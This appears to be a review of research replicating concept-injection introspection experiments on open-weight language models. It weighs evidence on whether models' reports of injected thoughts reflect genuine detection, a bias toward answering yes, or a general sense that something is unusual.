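Only a company's staff and people they give access to can inject vectors into a closed model such as Claude, so other researchers have repeated the experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. Macar and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma3-27B and Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Gemma most often both detected and correctly named a concept when it was injected at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4. That layer is about 60% of the way through the model, near Lindsey's best layer.

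The researchers tested seven versions of the prompt. With Lindsey's original wording, neither model gave any false positives, and both detected a moderate share of the injections, Qwen more than Gemma. The same was true when the researchers offered the model a concept of its choice, and when they told it to be conservative because only 20% of trials contained an injection, though the true share was still 50%. They also tried promising a reward for detection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. The models still detected injections without false positives, which is further evidence that they were not saying yes just so they could mention the concept.

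Other wordings hurt performance more. When the prompt required a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" format, Gemma detected far fewer injections, though Qwen did not. Both models detected fewer injections and gave more false positives when the prompt described injections as "strong associations" or as something on the tip of the tongue. They also did worse when asked, without explanation, whether they noticed anything unusual, as Lindsey had found with Opus 4.1.

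Macar and colleagues then tested only Gemma, keeping the content of the conversation but changing its form. When they removed the chat markers, dropped the role labels, or swapped the roles so that the "user" had to detect the injection, Gemma detected injections less often but still gave no false positives. When they turned the conversation into a dialogue between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, or a scene in a story about an AI, Gemma began to report injections that hadn't happened. Four of the variants led to such false claims, so the abstract's figure of 0% false positives across diverse prompts and dialogue formats is overstated. Detection still works after a fair amount of rewording, and it is most reliable when the model answers as the assistant it was trained to be.

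Detection rates also vary widely between concepts. Macar and colleagues tested 500 concepts and divided them at a detection rate of 32%. Gemma detected the 242 concepts above that rate 66.1% of the time on average, and the 258 below it 8.8% of the time. A model's average success rate therefore depends heavily on which words the experimenter chooses, and Lindsey's main list had only 50.

Lederman and Mahowald used an even longer list of 821 concepts. They combined each with 75 injection settings in a Qwen model and 32 in a Llama model, for nearly 88,000 trials. They also sorted the affirmative answers by whether they named the right concept, a wrong one or none. Lindsey's criteria count only the first group as successes. As in the Claude models, stronger injections made the answers less coherent. Qwen began to detect injections at lower strengths than Llama did and tolerated them better.

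### A small model with the same score

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, ran Lindsey's prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than any of these. At the best setting, it detected and named the concept 20% of the time. They point out that this exactly matches the figure for Claude, and conclude that the behavior is not exclusive to very large models. They then changed the task in several ways:

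| Task | Guessing | Average over all settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and name the concept (Lindsey's prompt) | 0% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Say what concept it is thinking about | 0% | 1.7% | 20% |
| Pick the concept from ten options | 10% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Pick the concept from two options | 50% | 24.2% | 55.6% |
| Decide whether there was an injection | 50% | 19.6% | 60% |
| Judge the strength of the injection (four levels) | 25% | 18.3% | 70% |

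The averages are below chance, probably because answers also had to be coherent and many settings disrupt the model too much for that. Even at the best settings, the model was only slightly better than chance at picking the injected concept from a list or deciding whether one had been injected. When the researchers injected two concepts at once, the model never named both.

The match with Claude is less impressive than it looks because the paper's appendix lists only ten concepts. The model gave its most probable answer to each, so 20% probably means two words. The 0% in the first row is the rate expected from guessing the word, not a measured false-positive rate.

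The 70% for strength judgements is even weaker evidence. Hahami and colleagues labelled strengths of 1 to 5 "weak", 5 to 10 "moderate", 10 to 15 "strong" and above 15 "very strong". The best setting in the table had a fixed strength of 9, so the right answer was always "moderate". A model that tended to answer "moderate" regardless of the strength would have scored well in that setting and badly elsewhere. The average of 18.3% is consistent with this, although incoherent answers would also lower the average.

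Hahami and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Detecting the Disturbance* and replaced these tests with better ones. They showed the model ten numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and injected a vector into the tokens of just one. They then prefilled the answer up to "It is located in SENTENCE" and checked which number the model assigned the highest probability. The prefill already contains the "yes", so a general push towards "yes" cannot help the model identify the right sentence.

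Llama identified the sentence that had received the injection far more often than chance when the injection was in one of the first few layers. With certain vectors, including those for "origami" and "recursion", it was right in all 50 trials. It could also identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. It did no better than chance at finding the sentence when the injection was in layers 11 to 20.

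This seems to conflict with Lindsey's result, where the best layer was two thirds of the way up, and even with the 20% in the first version of the Llama study, which came from layer 15 of 32. The results probably differ because the injections cover different tokens. In Lindsey's experiment, the injection continues into the answer, so the vector is present at the position where the model chooses its next word. In the sentence test, the injection stops before the question, so the information has to reach the answer through attention in the layers above the injection.

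Hahami and colleagues traced this in a version with five sentences, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They injected at layer 2 and measured how the last token's attention changed. In layer 3, all 32 attention heads shifted most towards the injected sentence. But the model needed many more layers to turn this into an answer. When the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer directly into a prediction, it was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, even though the disturbance shrank from layer to layer. Because the model needs so many layers, an injection at layer 20 leaves too few for it to work out which sentence was injected. When a model is asked about its past, a change can therefore be present in the cache but enter at too late a layer to affect the answer.

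*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a similar setup with numbered sentences for OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers. The experiment scales each vector to the typical length of the residual stream at the chosen layer, so a given strength causes the same relative disturbance at every layer. This makes layers easier to compare than in Lindsey's experiment.

### Newer models

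Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and Lindsey ran the experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure comes from a model several generations behind the current ones. Lindsey expected the ability to develop further as models improve, and Qwen's advantage over the smaller Gemma is consistent with this. However, the uneven results among the older Claude models are a reason not to extrapolate.

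System cards, the long reports companies publish on the testing of a new model, would be a natural place for newer injected-thoughts results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) both have chapters on model internals and on welfare, but neither table of contents lists an injected-thoughts test. Both cards do cover interviews in which the model answers questions about its own circumstances. According to the later card, Mythos 5.1's most frequent concern is whether its self-reports are valid, and it often notes that it may answer positively only because of its training. An interview alone cannot settle that, because the interviewer has no known state to compare the answers with, as an experimenter who injects a concept does.

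*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adapts the test to models that process images. It adds a picture to Lindsey's prompt and asks for three things in a fixed format: the main object in the picture, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was about. The experimenters vary the order of the questions. If the model has to name the object first, an injected concept may appear in that answer, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. Asking about the injection first removes that clue.

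## Whether a "yes" reports the injection or is a side effect of it

A drug that made people answer "yes" to every question would also make them answer correctly when asked whether they had taken it. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this causal bypassing, where an intervention causes an accurate self-report without acting through the state the report describes. Critics of Lindsey's experiment suspect something similar. An injection may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, or it may favor "yes" because that answer leads naturally to a mention of the concept. Or the model may detect that something is unusual without detecting that the cause lies in its own activations.

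The absence of false positives in Claude does not settle whether a "yes" reports the injection or is a side effect of it. A control trial has no injection and therefore none of its side effects, so the critics would also expect the model to say no.

### A general push toward "yes"

Lindsey tested whether injection makes models more likely to say "yes" regardless of the question by injecting the same concept vectors into Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". The injections did not make the models say "yes" more often.

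A much smaller model gave the opposite result. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, ran the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, and instead of counting answers they looked at the scores behind them. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. The difference between two of these scores measures how strongly the model leans toward "yes":

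d = logit(yes) − logit(no)

If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The two answers are equally likely when d = 0, and "no" is more likely when d is negative.

Hahami and colleagues asked Llama whether it had detected an injected thought in a particular sentence, and recorded how far the injection moved d. They then made the same injection while asking whether the Moon is made of green cheese, or whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical in all 40 combinations of layer and strength tested, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006. Injection made Llama more inclined to answer yes to both kinds of question, by about the same amount.

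For this model, the whole apparent effect was a bias. But the yes-or-no question was a poor measure of what the model could do. Hahami and colleagues also gave six models the sentence tests, which a general push toward "yes" cannot help a model pass. With five sentences to choose from, Llama 8B picked the right one about 88% of the time at its best setting, and a 3-billion-parameter version about 65%. A 1-billion-parameter version did no better than guessing until the researchers trained it on examples of its own altered activations. Information about the injection was therefore available to Llama 8B's later layers, even though its "yes" answers did not reflect it.

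In *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan compared the same kinds of question on 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five injection strengths. Each model's score was its shift on "Did you detect an injected thought?" minus its shift on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" A model that detected the injection should have a clearly positive score.

The score averaged 0.013 across the 14 models, which is practically zero, but individual models scored far from zero in both directions. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored +4.14 and a Llama model with 3 billion scored +3.27, while OLMo 7B scored −2.79 and Qwen 32B scored −2.83. The confidence interval given for the average, about 0.15 either way, is too narrow, because differences this large among only 14 models leave the average uncertain by at least a full logit. The result is better evidence that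 models differ a great deal than that the effect is absent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that in another Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, answers to unrelated questions shifted less than answers to the question about injection.

### Confidence that collapses toward even odds

Sridharan noticed that the more firmly a model would have said "no" to a question without an injection, the further the injection moved it toward "yes". This suggested that injection may weaken whatever preference the model has, bringing d closer to zero, rather than favoring "yes" in particular.

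Sridharan reversed the questions to distinguish a bias toward "yes" from a loss of confidence. "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?", and the question about detection became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" The bias should strengthen the correct "yes" to the Earth question, whereas a loss of confidence should weaken it.

After injection, Gemma 27B and Qwen 8B both moved strongly toward denying obvious facts. Qwen 235B moved toward "no" when asked whether the trial was a control, as a model that had noticed the injection should, but it also moved toward "no" on the facts. Other models fit this pattern less well. Gemma 1B moved toward "yes" on every question, and Qwen 14B became more inclined to say that an injection trial was a control. Sridharan suspects that some models misunderstood the reversed question about control trials. Across all the questions, though, strong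 initial preferences for either answer tended to shrink.

This matters for Lindsey's control, which counted how often Claude said "yes" and did not measure d. Suppose that an injection halves d on every question. If d starts at −3.5 for the question about detection, the probability of "yes" starts at 3%, which is about the highest false-positive rate compatible with Lindsey's 100 control trials. Halving d raises it to 15%. If d starts at −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", halving it raises the probability from 0.005% to 0.7%, and a hundred trials might well not produce a single "yes". An effect unrelated to introspection could therefore produce apparent detections without producing any "yes" answers to the control questions. Lindsey's control rules out a model that says "yes" to everything, but ruling out this subtler effect would require control questions with a similar starting d, or the logits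 themselves.

A loss of confidence can raise a model's chance of answering "yes" to 50%, but no higher. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma3-27B's activations that produces refusals. Gemma then output a claim of detection on 63.8% of injection trials and 7.3% of controls. The 50% limit applies only loosely here because Gemma wrote free answers instead of choosing between two tokens, but the loss of a preference for "no" still does not readily explain a majority of "yes" answers.

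### Is there a single "yes" direction?

A push toward "yes" could also come from the concept vectors themselves. Some of them might happen to point partly in a direction that makes the model answer affirmatively, in which case the "detected" concepts would just be the ones that lean furthest that way. Macar and colleagues tested this with the concepts that Gemma detected often and those it detected rarely. They took the average vector of each group and let u be the direction from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. Any concept vector v can then be split into a part along u and a remainder r:

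v = (v · u)u + r

They swapped one part at a time between the groups and found that both parts affected detection about equally. For the concepts that Gemma detected often, replacing the part along u lowered the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%, and replacing the remainder lowered it to 44.4%. For the others, the same swaps raised the rate from 8.8% to 34.2% and 32.8%, respectively. If u alone decided whether Gemma said "yes", swapping the part along u would have turned detected concepts into undetected ones and the reverse, and swapping the remainder would have had no effect.

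In a second test, they injected the difference between two concept vectors, both as A − B and as B − A. If a single direction were responsible for the "yes" answers, at most one of these could produce a "yes", since they push in opposite directions. But both did so for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected often, and for 3.2% of pairs that it detected rarely.

This is good evidence against a single "yes" direction, though Macar and colleagues allow that such a direction may contribute. It is much weaker evidence against Sridharan's explanation. A − B and B − A have the same length, so they may disturb the model about equally, and either could produce a "yes" if the cause is a general loss of confidence. But the amount of disturbance cannot be the whole explanation either, because in Lindsey's tests random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before Opus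 4.1 reacted at all.

The effect of injection also depends on training. Gemma with only pretraining claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so the injections did not push it toward "yes". In OLMo 3.1 32B, Macar and colleagues measured the effect after successive stages of post-training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, injections made it claim detection 11.5 percentage points less often. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, they made it claim detection 9.8 points more often. A simple bias toward "yes" cannot explain the decrease. A loss of confidence, which would move answers toward even odds, could explain it if the model said "yes" more than half the time without injection. It would also predict little change in the pretrained Gemma, whose odds were already nearly even.

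### An opening to mention the concept

An injected concept makes words related to it more likely. An answer that begins "Yes, I detect an injected thought" can naturally go on to use such a word, whereas an answer of "No" usually stops there. The model's prediction of its first word may reflect what could follow, so "yes" might become more likely simply because "bread" or "dust" can come after it.

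One variant of Lindsey's prompt removes this reason to say "yes" by letting Opus 4.1 talk about any concept after a "no". But the 18% success rate under that variant comes from nine successes in 50 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. Lindsey's result alone does not rule out that the rate fell by half from the original 20%.

Macar and colleagues strengthened the case that a "yes" reports the injection by varying the prompt. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections even when answering "yes" and then naming a concept such as "bread" would have earned a penalty. The failures in Lindsey's experiment also support this, because when Opus 4.1 denied any injection and then wrote about a calm ocean, it brought up the concept without first saying "yes".

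The tests by Sridharan and by Hahami and colleagues fit this explanation even less well. Sridharan told the models to respond with only "YES" or "NO", and Hahami and colleagues measured the scores of those two words directly. Injection still shifted d, even though the models were not due to mention the concept afterward. This explanation has the least support of all the deflationary ones.

### Noticing only that something is unusual

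Even if the "yes" is a real response to the injection and not a bias, it may be a response to something very general. Sridharan told the models that there might be an injected thought about, say, oceans, and asked whether they had detected it. In some trials the injected vector was for "oceans", and in others it was for an unrelated word such as "masquerades". If the models could tell what had been injected, they should have leaned toward "yes" much more in the first case. None of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree. They seemed to respond to the presence of an injected pattern, whatever it stood for.

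Singh and colleagues extend the objection by asking whether the models respond to injections in particular. In Lindsey's design, every trial has either an injection or nothing unusual, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual here" are true on exactly the same trials. The counts below are invented to show the problem. Each row is an imaginary system, and each cell is the number of times it claims an injection in 100 trials.

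| Invented system | Nothing done | Concept injected | Odd prompt, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to anything unusual | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Responds only to changes in its activations made from outside | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A two-way experiment yields only the first two columns, which are the same for both systems. Each system is right on 120 of 200 trials. More trials would make these numbers more precise but wouldn't tell the systems apart. The third column distinguishes them because it covers trials where the text is strange but nobody has altered the activations.

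Singh and colleagues added this third kind of trial, called the "gaslight" condition. Before the usual explanation of the experiment, they put about twenty sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, that nothing else mattered and that it had to bring the concept up in every response. They used 32 concepts, including sushi, Zurich, justice and patience. On injection trials, they left these sentences out and added the concept vector to the activations at the tokens of the final question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" They continued the injection into the answer only with Gemma, because doing so made the other models' output unintelligible.

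The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. For each, the researchers searched for the layer and strength at which the model recognized injections most accurately.

#### With two answer options

The models first had to choose between "injected" and "not injected", as in Lindsey's experiment. Llama 70B and Qwen 3 32B gave very few false positives and detected a fair share of the injections. Llama 70B detected them at a substantially higher rate than Claude, so it would rank above Claude if the two-way test were taken as a measure of introspection. But both models also reported injections when the researchers had only told them they were obsessed with something.

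Gemma never claimed an injection on control trials and reported 10.9% of the real injections, but it claimed an injection on 48.5% of trials with the obsession prompt. Llama 8B claimed an injection at similar rates on injection trials (35.8%) and obsession trials (32.9%), though it also did so on 19.6% of controls. Qwen 2.5 72B hardly ever claimed an injection and did not reproduce Lindsey's effect.

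One could defend the models' answer, because the prompt describes an injected thought as a concept placed in the model's mind, and twenty sentences about sushi do something similar. "Injected" may be the closer of the two available answers, so the version with a third option matters more.

#### With three answer options

In this version, the researchers told the model that a third of the trials would have an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third neither, and asked it to identify which kind each trial was. The obsession sentences were in the text, so the task might seem easy.

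The models failed, in different ways. With the researchers' main prompt, Llama 70B performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen 3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma failed as well. Llama 8B's answers were close to random on both kinds of intervention. A second prompt, written as a conversation, gave these results for Llama 70B:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
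|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsession sentences | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, Llama was about as likely to blame the prompt as to report an injection. Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, which is correct if the test is whether the model can name the source. But Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after the obsession sentences, and it was right on about 45% of trials overall, where guessing would give 33%. A mechanism that detects only oddity could produce this pattern if it registered injections as odder than the sentences. A weak and unreliable sensitivity to the source would also produce it. The results varied a lot between concepts, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either explanation.

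#### How much the three-way test shows

Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models are unable to introspect. They think a model could probably be trained to tell the two kinds of trial apart, and they point out that knowing the source of a state differs from representing it. A system might keep track of its own thoughts without knowing how they got there, just as people can report that a tune is in their head without always knowing why. Conversely, a mechanism that only detects unusually large activations might pass the three-way test, so passing would not establish introspection in their sense.

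The experiment undermines the claim that a "yes" specifically tracks interventions on the activations. Lindsey's fourth criterion requires less than that, and an anomaly detector that responds to the model's internal state may satisfy it.

The choice of layer makes the comparison with Claude less certain. Lindsey's injections into Opus 4.1 worked best about two thirds of the way up. Singh and colleagues searched for the best layers and chose very early ones. They used layer 2 of 80 for Llama 70B, and layers 2 to 8 for Gemma and Qwen 3 32B. At layer 2 the model has done little more than look up the tokens, so adding a vector there is close to changing the input itself. That may make it especially hard for a model to distinguish an injection from a strange prompt. Requiring good results in the middle layers too might have given the models a better chance, but it might also have led to the same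 result, since the search included middle and late layers and they were less favorable.

### From open models to Claude

In *LLM Introspection*, published in December, Shiller (2026) reproduced the existing set-ups on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without assuming introspection. Shiller calls the overall picture "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like access to internal states. In Shiller's view, these factors generally weaken the case for introspection, but a definite verdict is not yet possible.

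Shiller also considered how training can hide an ability. Companies train their assistants to present themselves in a certain way, and an assistant that has learned to deny having mental states may answer "no" whatever its activations are like. The experiment on Gemma's refusals shows how large this effect can be. Before the researchers removed the refusal direction, Gemma detected only 10.8% of injections at that strength. A low rate of "yes" is therefore no easier to interpret than a high one.

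How people read this mixed evidence depends on what they expected beforehand. Shiller starts from the position that we should not assume that current training methods are likely to produce introspection. From there, if ordinary side effects can explain most of the data, there is little reason to assume anything more. Someone who thought training was likely to produce some self-monitoring could regard the same data as a real but weak signal with a lot of noise. Even on that view, a "yes" from an open model is poor evidence by itself, because the unrelated questions and the obsession prompts can produce similar shifts and answers.

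It is harder to say whether the same is true of Claude. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the bias they found may not arise in models with enough capacity, since Lindsey's control questions did not reveal it in Opus 4 and 4.1. But size alone does not neatly predict the results in open models. Sridharan's highest score came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters and the lowest from one with 32 billion. Another replication, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, tested many injection strengths and several layers on a model far larger than most of the others and found no case that met Lindsey's strict criteria. Llama 70B's good score in the two-way test does not contradict this, because Singh and colleagues counted claims of detection in that test, whereas Lindsey's criteria also require the model to identify the right concept.

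Post-training may matter more than size. OLMo's training stages changed the direction of the effect without changing the number of parameters, and Lindsey's variants of Claude differed widely although they shared a pretrained network. Public Claude models were trained differently from Llama or Qwen, in ways that outsiders cannot inspect. Results from open models can therefore show that a "yes" has other possible causes, but not what caused it in Opus 4.1.

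Outsiders cannot run the missing tests on Claude, so Shiller places the burden on researchers with access to show that their models are different. Two of the experiments would carry over almost unchanged. Anthropic could measure how far injections shift the logits on unrelated questions, including some where Claude's "no" is at most as firm as its "no" about injected thoughts. It could also tell Claude that it is obsessed with bread and, without changing its activations, ask whether it detects an injected thought.

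## Detecting that something is wrong and naming what it is

Lindsey's success rate combines two abilities, detection and identification. Detection means saying that there was an injection, whether or not the model can tell what it was, and identification means naming the concept.

Identification is easier to explain than detection, though it may look harder. Adding the vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that has already answered "yes" and now has to name something may produce the right word without having recognized anything. Detection requires the model to answer "yes" with an injection and "no" without one, and the meaning of "bread" doesn't favor either answer.

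In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues measured detection of an injected concept separately from identification. To test identification alone, they prefilled Gemma3-27B's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and checked whether the model went on to name the concept. Detection peaked when they injected the concept in the middle layers, but identification with the prefill kept improving toward the late layers, where the residual stream is close to being converted into the next word. Across concepts, detection and identification rates were positively correlated only for injections in the middle-to-late layers.

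### Detection without the right name

Lederman and Mahowald found the same split in two much larger models. Across their 821 concepts, both models claimed to detect an injection far more often than they named it correctly:

| Model | Detection at the best layer | Correct naming at the best layer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 0 of 50 |

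These rates are averages over several injection strengths, and they leave out incoherent answers, which Lindsey counted as failures. For Llama, they also include only strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer. They therefore can't be compared with Claude's 20% or with the failed replication on the same Llama model. The gap between detection and naming is more informative, because both rates come from the same set of answers.

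When the models named a wrong concept, it was often the same one. Of Qwen's 4,733 specific but wrong answers, 75% were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. "Apple" seems to be a default word for Qwen, which gave it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word" without any injection. But the probability was only 2.4% for "Pick a random word", and Llama gave "apple" only 0.01% when asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald do not settle why the models favor "apple". Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, according to published ratings of English words. Llama's wrong guesses showed the same pattern.

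The researchers conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models register that something is unusual but not what it is. In their view, the models then fill in a likely word, and a correct name comes from the injection itself, which pushes the model to talk about the concept. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people often explain their own responses with plausible stories they make up afterwards.

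How often the models guessed wrong is better evidence for this account than what they guessed. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the models had some access to the content, their errors would be related to it, as "rice" is to "bread". But their grading instructions counted anything in the same semantic neighborhood as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning" or "cold" for "snow", so near misses could not show up among the errors. Even with this lenient grading, at the layer where Qwen detected the most injections, at least three quarters of its detections came without even a loosely related word.

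### Priming and timing

Lederman and Mahowald tested whether detecting an injection and naming the concept could change separately by replacing the assistant's prewritten "Ok." with the concept's name, such as "Bread." Without an injection, neither model ever reported one even then, so they did not treat an odd word in their own turn as a sign of an injected thought.

On trials with an injection, this priming improved naming more than detection at every layer. For Qwen at layer 35, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, whereas the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. For Llama at layer 40, correct naming rose from 8.1% to 17.4% and detection from 28.7% to 36.5%. The share of Llama's detections that included the correct name therefore rose from about 28% to 48%.

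Priming also helps detection, though less than it helps naming, and at one late layer in Qwen it slightly reduced detection. The concept word was in the transcript and the model could have copied it, so the extra correct names are not evidence of introspection. They do show that a model can detect an injection through its activations and get the name from somewhere else. Stopping the injection before the answer also separated detection from naming, since Qwen's detection hardly changed but it mentioned the concept less often.

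The timing of the answers fits this account. Wrong guesses such as "apple" first appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers. Correct names first appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and after about 43 words when it was at layer 35. The researchers also used another language model to go through nearly 3,000 of the answers word by word. It could often identify from the first word whether Qwen was claiming detection, but correct names came late and were comparatively rare.

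Detection is to be expected before naming, since the question asks about detection first. Right names come later than wrong ones, which suggests that Qwen defaults to "apple" unless the injection has had time to push it toward another word. By the 43rd word, the model has also written text that may itself hint at the concept.

### Other explanations for the "yes"

A detector that ignores content is hard to distinguish from a bias toward answering "yes". Lederman and Mahowald found little such bias on unrelated questions, so they tried questions closer to the injection prompt. While injecting concepts, they asked the model whether it had hands it could feel, whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

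At many layers, the models claimed that the other model had an injected thought about as often as they claimed to have one themselves. Even at layer 30, where Qwen's answers about itself stood out more clearly, strong injections led it to report feeling hands in 29% of coherent answers and to accept the story about the cow in 16%. Both rates were lower than its rate of detecting injections into itself, so the bias toward saying yes does not explain the whole effect at that layer, though it probably explains some of it.

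In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers took the gap between Qwen's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They have since lost confidence in that interpretation, because the prompt about the other model included a whole conversation and was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself with an equally long prompt, detection at the early layers fell to about the same low level. A short prompt about another model raised the detection rate considerably, though it often stayed below the rate when Qwen was asked about itself. Some first-person advantage may therefore be real, but it is sensitive to the prompt's wording.

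The models also showed signs of detection in trials where they answered "no". When the researchers read predictions from the middle layers, "yes" was far more likely relative to "no" than in control trials. This advantage disappeared in the last layers, apparently because something late in the network restores the "no" that the injection has weakened. On unrelated questions, injections mostly lowered the relative probability of "yes".

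### A default "no" and how an injection weakens it

Macar and colleagues traced a mechanism of this kind in Gemma. They swapped the outputs of individual components between runs with and without an injection at layer 37. If detection falls when a component's output in an injected run is replaced with its output from a run without an injection, detection depends on that component's response to the injection. If the model claims to detect an injection when the reverse swap is made in a run without one, the component's response is at least partly sufficient to produce that claim.

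Attention had little effect on detection. The small neural network in layer 45 had the largest effect, and replacing its output lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when the researchers transferred it to a run without an injection.

To see what this network computes, they used a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the first one's output. The transcoder does this with many simpler units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

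The researchers ranked the features by how strongly each pushed Gemma's answer toward "no", and called the top 200 "gates". Many gates normally respond to text just before or inside a negative answer. They tend to be most active without an injection, and they weaken as an injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector.

The gates weaken because features in earlier layers, mostly just after the injection, suppress them. Each of these features becomes more active as the residual stream moves further in one particular direction. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers and count hundreds of thousands. Some are related to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections or abrupt transitions in informal text.

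A toy version with two carriers and one gate shows how this works. Let x be the distance that an injection moves the residual stream along some direction. One carrier responds to positive x and the other to negative x:

e₁ = max(0, x)

e₂ = max(0, −x)

gate = max(0, 10 − 2e₁ − 2e₂)

Without an injection, x is 0 and the gate stays at 10, so the model answers "no". At x = 4, the first carrier reaches 4 and the gate falls to 2. At x = −4, the second carrier reaches 4 and the gate again falls to 2. Injections in opposite directions can therefore both produce a "yes", as happened with some of the differences between concept vectors.

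The researchers tested the circuit by changing the features directly:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Set the gates to their no-injection level during an injection | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Set the gates to their injection level when there is no injection | Claims of detection rise to as much as 25.1% |
| Set the gates to their no-injection level, with the claim of detection prefilled | Correct naming falls from 57.7% to 46.2% |
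| Reset the evidence carriers that act on the highest-ranked gate | That gate's activity roughly doubles |
| Reset the 200 features that most favor "yes" | Detection hardly changes |

The first two results show that the gates affect detection in both directions. The third is the most direct evidence that detection and identification are separate, since Gemma kept most of its ability to name the concept when the gates stopped it from claiming detection. In the last result, Gemma claims detection mainly because the features favoring "no" become weaker, which also counts against the explanation that it is simply pushed toward "yes".

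The evidence for the carriers is less clear. Resetting the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, probably because many carriers contribute. The activity of the highest-ranked gate also only weakly predicts which concepts Gemma detects, with a correlation of −0.23.

Detection in this circuit is not fully content-agnostic, because some carriers depend on the concept. This could help explain why Gemma detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. But different carriers act on the same gates, so information about which concept was injected can be lost before the model answers "yes". Gemma could therefore use concept-specific features to detect an injection and still need another mechanism to name the concept.

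The gates could simply respond to unusual activations, like the alarm that Singh and colleagues imagined, rather than represent anything about Gemma's own thoughts. Gemma also often claimed an injection when Singh and colleagues gave it only an obsession prompt. Recording the gates during such trials would show whether a strange prompt also weakens them.

### Where the ability comes from

With only pretraining, Gemma could not tell injection trials from controls, and its highest-ranked gate responded much less to injections. OLMo 3.1 32B gained the ability to distinguish the two kinds of trial during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to make the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. It still lacked this ability after the previous stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

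To find out what made the difference, Macar and colleagues trained several versions of OLMo's supervised fine-tuned checkpoint on 5,000 pairs of answers. The middle column below gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

| Further training | Detection minus false positives (points) | Detected and named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| A different method that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
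| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| DPO with better and worse answers reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

Training on the better answers alone was not enough, so the ability seems to depend on the contrast with worse ones. The subject of the training data mattered less, since training on any single subject area produced the ability to varying degrees. DPO also worked on the pretrained model without any supervised fine-tuning. The researchers did not find out why contrasting answers leads to the ability.

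The last column shows that correctly naming the concept is weak evidence that a model can detect injections. The version that only imitated better answers claimed detection less often with an injection than without one, yet it claimed detection and correctly named the concept in 4.6% of injection trials. OLMo's official DPO version, which could tell the two kinds of trial apart, did so in 3.5%.

Post-training can also suppress the ability, as Macar and colleagues found when they weakened Gemma's learned refusal. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of trials, and Gemma both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. It named the concept correctly in roughly 40% of detections before and after the change, so refusal seems to have suppressed reports of detection more than correct naming. The gates responded to injections as usual, which suggests that they are not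 just part of the refusal mechanism.

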